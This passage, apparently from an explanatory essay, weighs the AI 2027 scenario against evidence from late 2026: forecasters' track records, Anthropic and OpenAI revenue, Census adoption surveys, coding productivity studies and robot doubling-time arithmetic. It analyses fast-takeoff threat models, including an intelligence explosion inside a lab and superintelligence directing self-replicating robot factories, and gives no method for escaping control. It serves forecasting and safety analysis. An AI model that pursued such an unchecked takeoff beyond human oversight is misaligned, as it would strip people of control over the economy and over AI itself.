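An acceleration would show up on Epoch's index as more points gained each year. Suppose the index initially rises 15 points a year and half of that comes from algorithmic progress. If AI then makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, the index gains about 19 points a year, but one unusually good model could produce the same difference. If AI makes it ten times as fast, the index gains about 7 points a month, which would be obvious, but the takeoff would already have begun.

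Both sides should therefore expect to see steady exponential progress now. Lifland and colleagues think progress will look exponential until AI gets close to automating coding, and only then speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid growth in test scores because they expect the obstacles to lie elsewhere. The blog Second Thoughts even wrote that the two views make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. It softened this claim after Lifland objected that evidence will appear earlier, though finding and interpreting it will take careful experiments.

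Lifland's position seems right. Under the two views, research speed inside AI companies should diverge before the public graphs do, because a fast takeoff begins there. A single increase wouldn't be enough to show a fast takeoff, since reasoning models produced one without any feedback loop. Several increases in a row, each following further automation, would be much stronger evidence.

### How other forecasters did

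Forecasters overestimated some kinds of AI progress in 2025 and underestimated others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey by the AI Digest as a way to track something like an AI 2027 worldview. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They expected AI companies to earn only about half of what the companies actually earned.

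In 2026 several forecasters found that they had underestimated what AI would be able to do. A METR researcher made predictions on January 14, and weeks later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the ones about software were already much too conservative. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she describes deciding that this prediction had failed too, then finding the case more ambiguous. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, reversing its author's earlier expectation.

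These corrections mostly concern programming, where AI has improved fastest, so they are weaker evidence about AI in general. Larger groups of forecasters still expect AGI later than the scenario writers do. According to the scorecard for Situational Awareness, forecasters on Metaculus in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. These forecasts do not address how fast takeoff would be.

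The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had cut their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Their August forecasts were slightly earlier still, but they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

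The August update also extrapolated uplift. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes coding at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. Extrapolating revenue and the time horizon gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking, but the same few people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favored numbers that fit their existing views.

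In the same update, Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AI at the level of top experts hadn't moved closer together as Kokotajlo's date approached. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

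## How quickly the economy absorbs AI

By late 2026 customers were buying AI at a very high rate, but most firms still reported little effect on their output or staff. How soon the rest of the world changes depends not only on progress inside a few AI companies, but also on how quickly other firms find good uses for AI and how quickly people build the factories, power plants and robots.

### Revenue and users

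Anthropic's sales are the strongest evidence that the economy is absorbing AI quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports, from the prospectus for the company's public share sale, that revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone at $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but at that rate revenue still doubles in under six months. The 2026 figures are less certain than the earlier ones, because a US prospectus has to include audited annual accounts, while quarterly results are usually unaudited.

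OpenAI's figures are unaudited and come mostly from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but OpenAI's finance chief later said the figure was close to $50 billion at the end of that month. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

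The two companies' combined third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $108 billion a year, though they count revenue differently. The industry reached Aschenbrenner's $100 billion within a few months of his mid-2026 date. Wiblin's July projection of $200 billion by the end of the year now looks too high, because another quarter of 47% growth would take Anthropic to an annual rate of about $100 billion, and OpenAI has stopped growing for the moment.

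These sums are still only about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output, but that could change quickly. If AI revenue tripled every year, it would reach nearly $9 trillion in four years. But customers would then have to find uses for AI worth at least that much to them.

Many more people use AI than pay for it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users.

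### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is slightly faster than businesses had planned. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December to May, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

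The longer trend is harder to read because the bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and since then it has asked about any business function. Under the old question, adoption rose 3.9 percentage points in a year, a 68% increase, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Those figures imply fewer than 10% of firms were using AI, so much of the apparent jump to 17% came from the new wording. On October 19 the bureau changed the question again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

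Counting firms also gives a small shop the same weight as a company with 100,000 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, finds that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Most adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

Other surveys find much wider use, but seldom large effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had taken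 part in the bank's training program. Of these businesses, 86% used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

These surveys make it unlikely that AI has already transformed most of the firms that use it, but they don't show that AI has had no effect. Executives could easily overlook a productivity gain of 1%, and the survey by Yotzov and colleagues came out before most of the rise in AI revenue in 2026.

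### More code, fewer finished products

Programming is the best place to look for larger effects, since programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and found that monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

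AI may not account for the whole increase, which also reflects changes that affected everyone at the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's progress with that of coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had made output 1.46 times as high. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adopting AI at only 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically firm. Those methods may understate a benefit that grows with use.

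Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months. He and his colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was due to practice and how much to better models, because several new models came out during the same period. If developers needed nine months of practice, other firms will face a similar delay, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If better models were the main cause, a firm that starts now could see similar gains much sooner.

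The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review became the norm. The company didn't have to undo changes more often, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues treat the company as an upper bound because it paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment. They also couldn't measure how much the added code accomplished.

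*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines records of AI use by more than 100,000 developers with data on their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The latest coding agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but software releases rose by only about 30%. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased moderately, but total use did not increase.

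Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one can hardly replace the other. If the two have equal weight in the standard formula used earlier for labor and computing power, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%.

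That ceiling applies to the way people write software now. It would rise if AI could also decide what to build, test it and approve its release. The app figures have another limitation. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, so better tools could produce better apps without increasing total usage time.

### Young workers

The clearest sign that AI may be affecting jobs is among young people. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. AI could plausibly affect beginners first because it does well at the routine tasks firms give them, and because firms can cut junior jobs by not hiring, without dismissing anyone.

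The competing explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Software jobs are among the most exposed to AI, so both explanations predict a fall in employment in the same occupations. Comparing young and older workers within one firm would control for any shock that affected the whole firm equally, but not for higher interest rates if the firm responded to them mainly by hiring fewer beginners.

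AI probably explains some of the gap, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Even if AI caused all of it, the effect would be limited to one age group in certain jobs. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by only 0.7% over three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

### Why revenue can rise before productivity

AI revenue measures what customers spend, while productivity measures what they produce per hour of work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The AI company records that money as revenue immediately, but the customer becomes more productive only if the added code proves useful, which may take years or never happen.

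AI spending is also concentrated. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier. These included more than half of the Fortune 500, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A few thousand companies can therefore produce rapid revenue growth while the typical firm barely changes.

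Even a large benefit from AI would be hard to see in national statistics at present. If customers gained twice what they paid, the benefit at the current rate of sales would be about $216 billion a year, or 0.2% of world output. Revenue can also understate the benefit, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and, according to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

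Strong sales show that customers expect AI to be worth buying, but they are weak evidence about which forecast of economic growth is closer. Wachter and Wachter contrast two very different forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years, while Amodei expects it to compress decades of scientific progress into years.

### Robots that build robots

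*AI 2027* depicts the physical economy changing much faster than any of these figures suggest. In its race ending, the United States and China create special economic zones in 2028, where AI can direct the building of factories without the usual regulations. Robots build more robots and factories, and this industrial explosion continues through 2029.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. AI first directs human workers, then runs factories staffed entirely by robots, and finally uses nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to begin after the intelligence explosion and to be slower. The first stage needs no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at managing physical work. It should sharply raise output per worker in ordinary factories.

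The speed of the second stage depends on the robot doubling time, which is how long the robots take to double their own number. A simple formula, which ignores construction delays, is:

doubling time = 0.69 × work needed per new robot ÷ share of robots' time spent on expansion

The work needed to build a robot includes building its share of the factories, mines and power plants. If that total is one year of a robot's work, and the robots spend half their time on expansion, their number doubles in about 1.4 years. If they spend all their time on expansion, it doubles in about eight months, but they produce nothing for people to use.

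Suppose there are 1 million capable robots at the start of 2028. The number of robots then depends on the doubling time as follows:

| Doubling time | Robots at the end of 2029 | Time to reach about 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 2 million | 20 years |
| 1 year | 4 million | 10 years |
| 6 months | 16 million | 5 years |
| 3 months | 256 million | 2.5 years |

The doubling time could also shorten as designs improve. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the number of robots reaches a billion in about four and a half years. To transform the economy by the end of 2029, the robots would need to double every few months or start from a much larger number.

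Existing factories might supply that stock. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out that a humanoid robot uses mostly the same kinds of parts as a car, and the world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. The article estimates that a robot made at that scale would cost tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced $30-an-hour labor would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

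This is a good argument that companies would want as many capable robots as they could get. But six weeks is how long a robot takes to earn back its price, not how long it takes to build another one and the factory that makes it. If demand ran far ahead of supply, the price would rise, and wages might fall in jobs that robots could do. The calculation also assumes that the robot can do the worker's whole job. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, but its low price doesn't mean it can replace a factory worker.

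### Power, chips and construction

Electricity would hardly limit the number of robots at first. If each used 500 watts on average, 4 million would need 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. A billion would need 500 gigawatts, roughly as much as the United States uses now, not counting the power for the factories and data centers that support them. Data center developers in some places already wait years for grid connections and large gas turbines.

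Chips would be a problem sooner. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and new plants take years to build and equip. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. If plants still took three years, only those begun by 2025 could produce chips in 2028. The first two years of an industrial explosion would therefore depend mostly on plants already built or under construction when it began, along with any chips that companies could divert from other products.

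Anthropic's accounts suggest that computing power is already scarce. The company says that computing power costs significantly more on short-term commitments than under its long-term deals, and that this extra cost was the main reason for its third-quarter operating loss. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

A special economic zone could remove permit delays, and a superintelligence might design plants that are quicker to build. But builders would still need machines, materials and workers from suppliers outside the zone, which would also have to expand. Without a way around such limits, takeoff follows the slow feedback cycle that Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten, in which AI gets slightly better, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the gains to improve again over decades.

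### A takeoff that doesn't wait for customers

The fast side's main reply, which the AI Futures Project made to Narayanan and Kapoor, is that a takeoff inside a laboratory doesn't depend on adoption. The reply is right about the laboratory, so the Census figures, and even the lack of a productivity boom, are weak evidence against AI 2027's account of what happens inside OpenBrain.

The reply doesn't explain how the laboratory pays for a longer takeoff. Existing chips and cash may be enough for a takeoff that lasts one year, but if it lasts five, the laboratory needs customers or investors to pay for new data centers. OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and Hindustan Times reports that it recently reduced both the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation. Slow adoption could then delay the research too, through the link between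 revenue and investment in the GATE model.

AI 2027 leaves open how a superintelligence would turn its designs into working factories within a year or two. Governments would have to approve special economic zones almost at once, and suppliers would have to deliver far more than they do now. The AI would have to learn to run unfamiliar machinery with little time for trial and error. The scenario relies on superintelligence to overcome these obstacles, so its dates of 2028 and 2029 depend on skill at AI research carrying over to manufacturing and politics.
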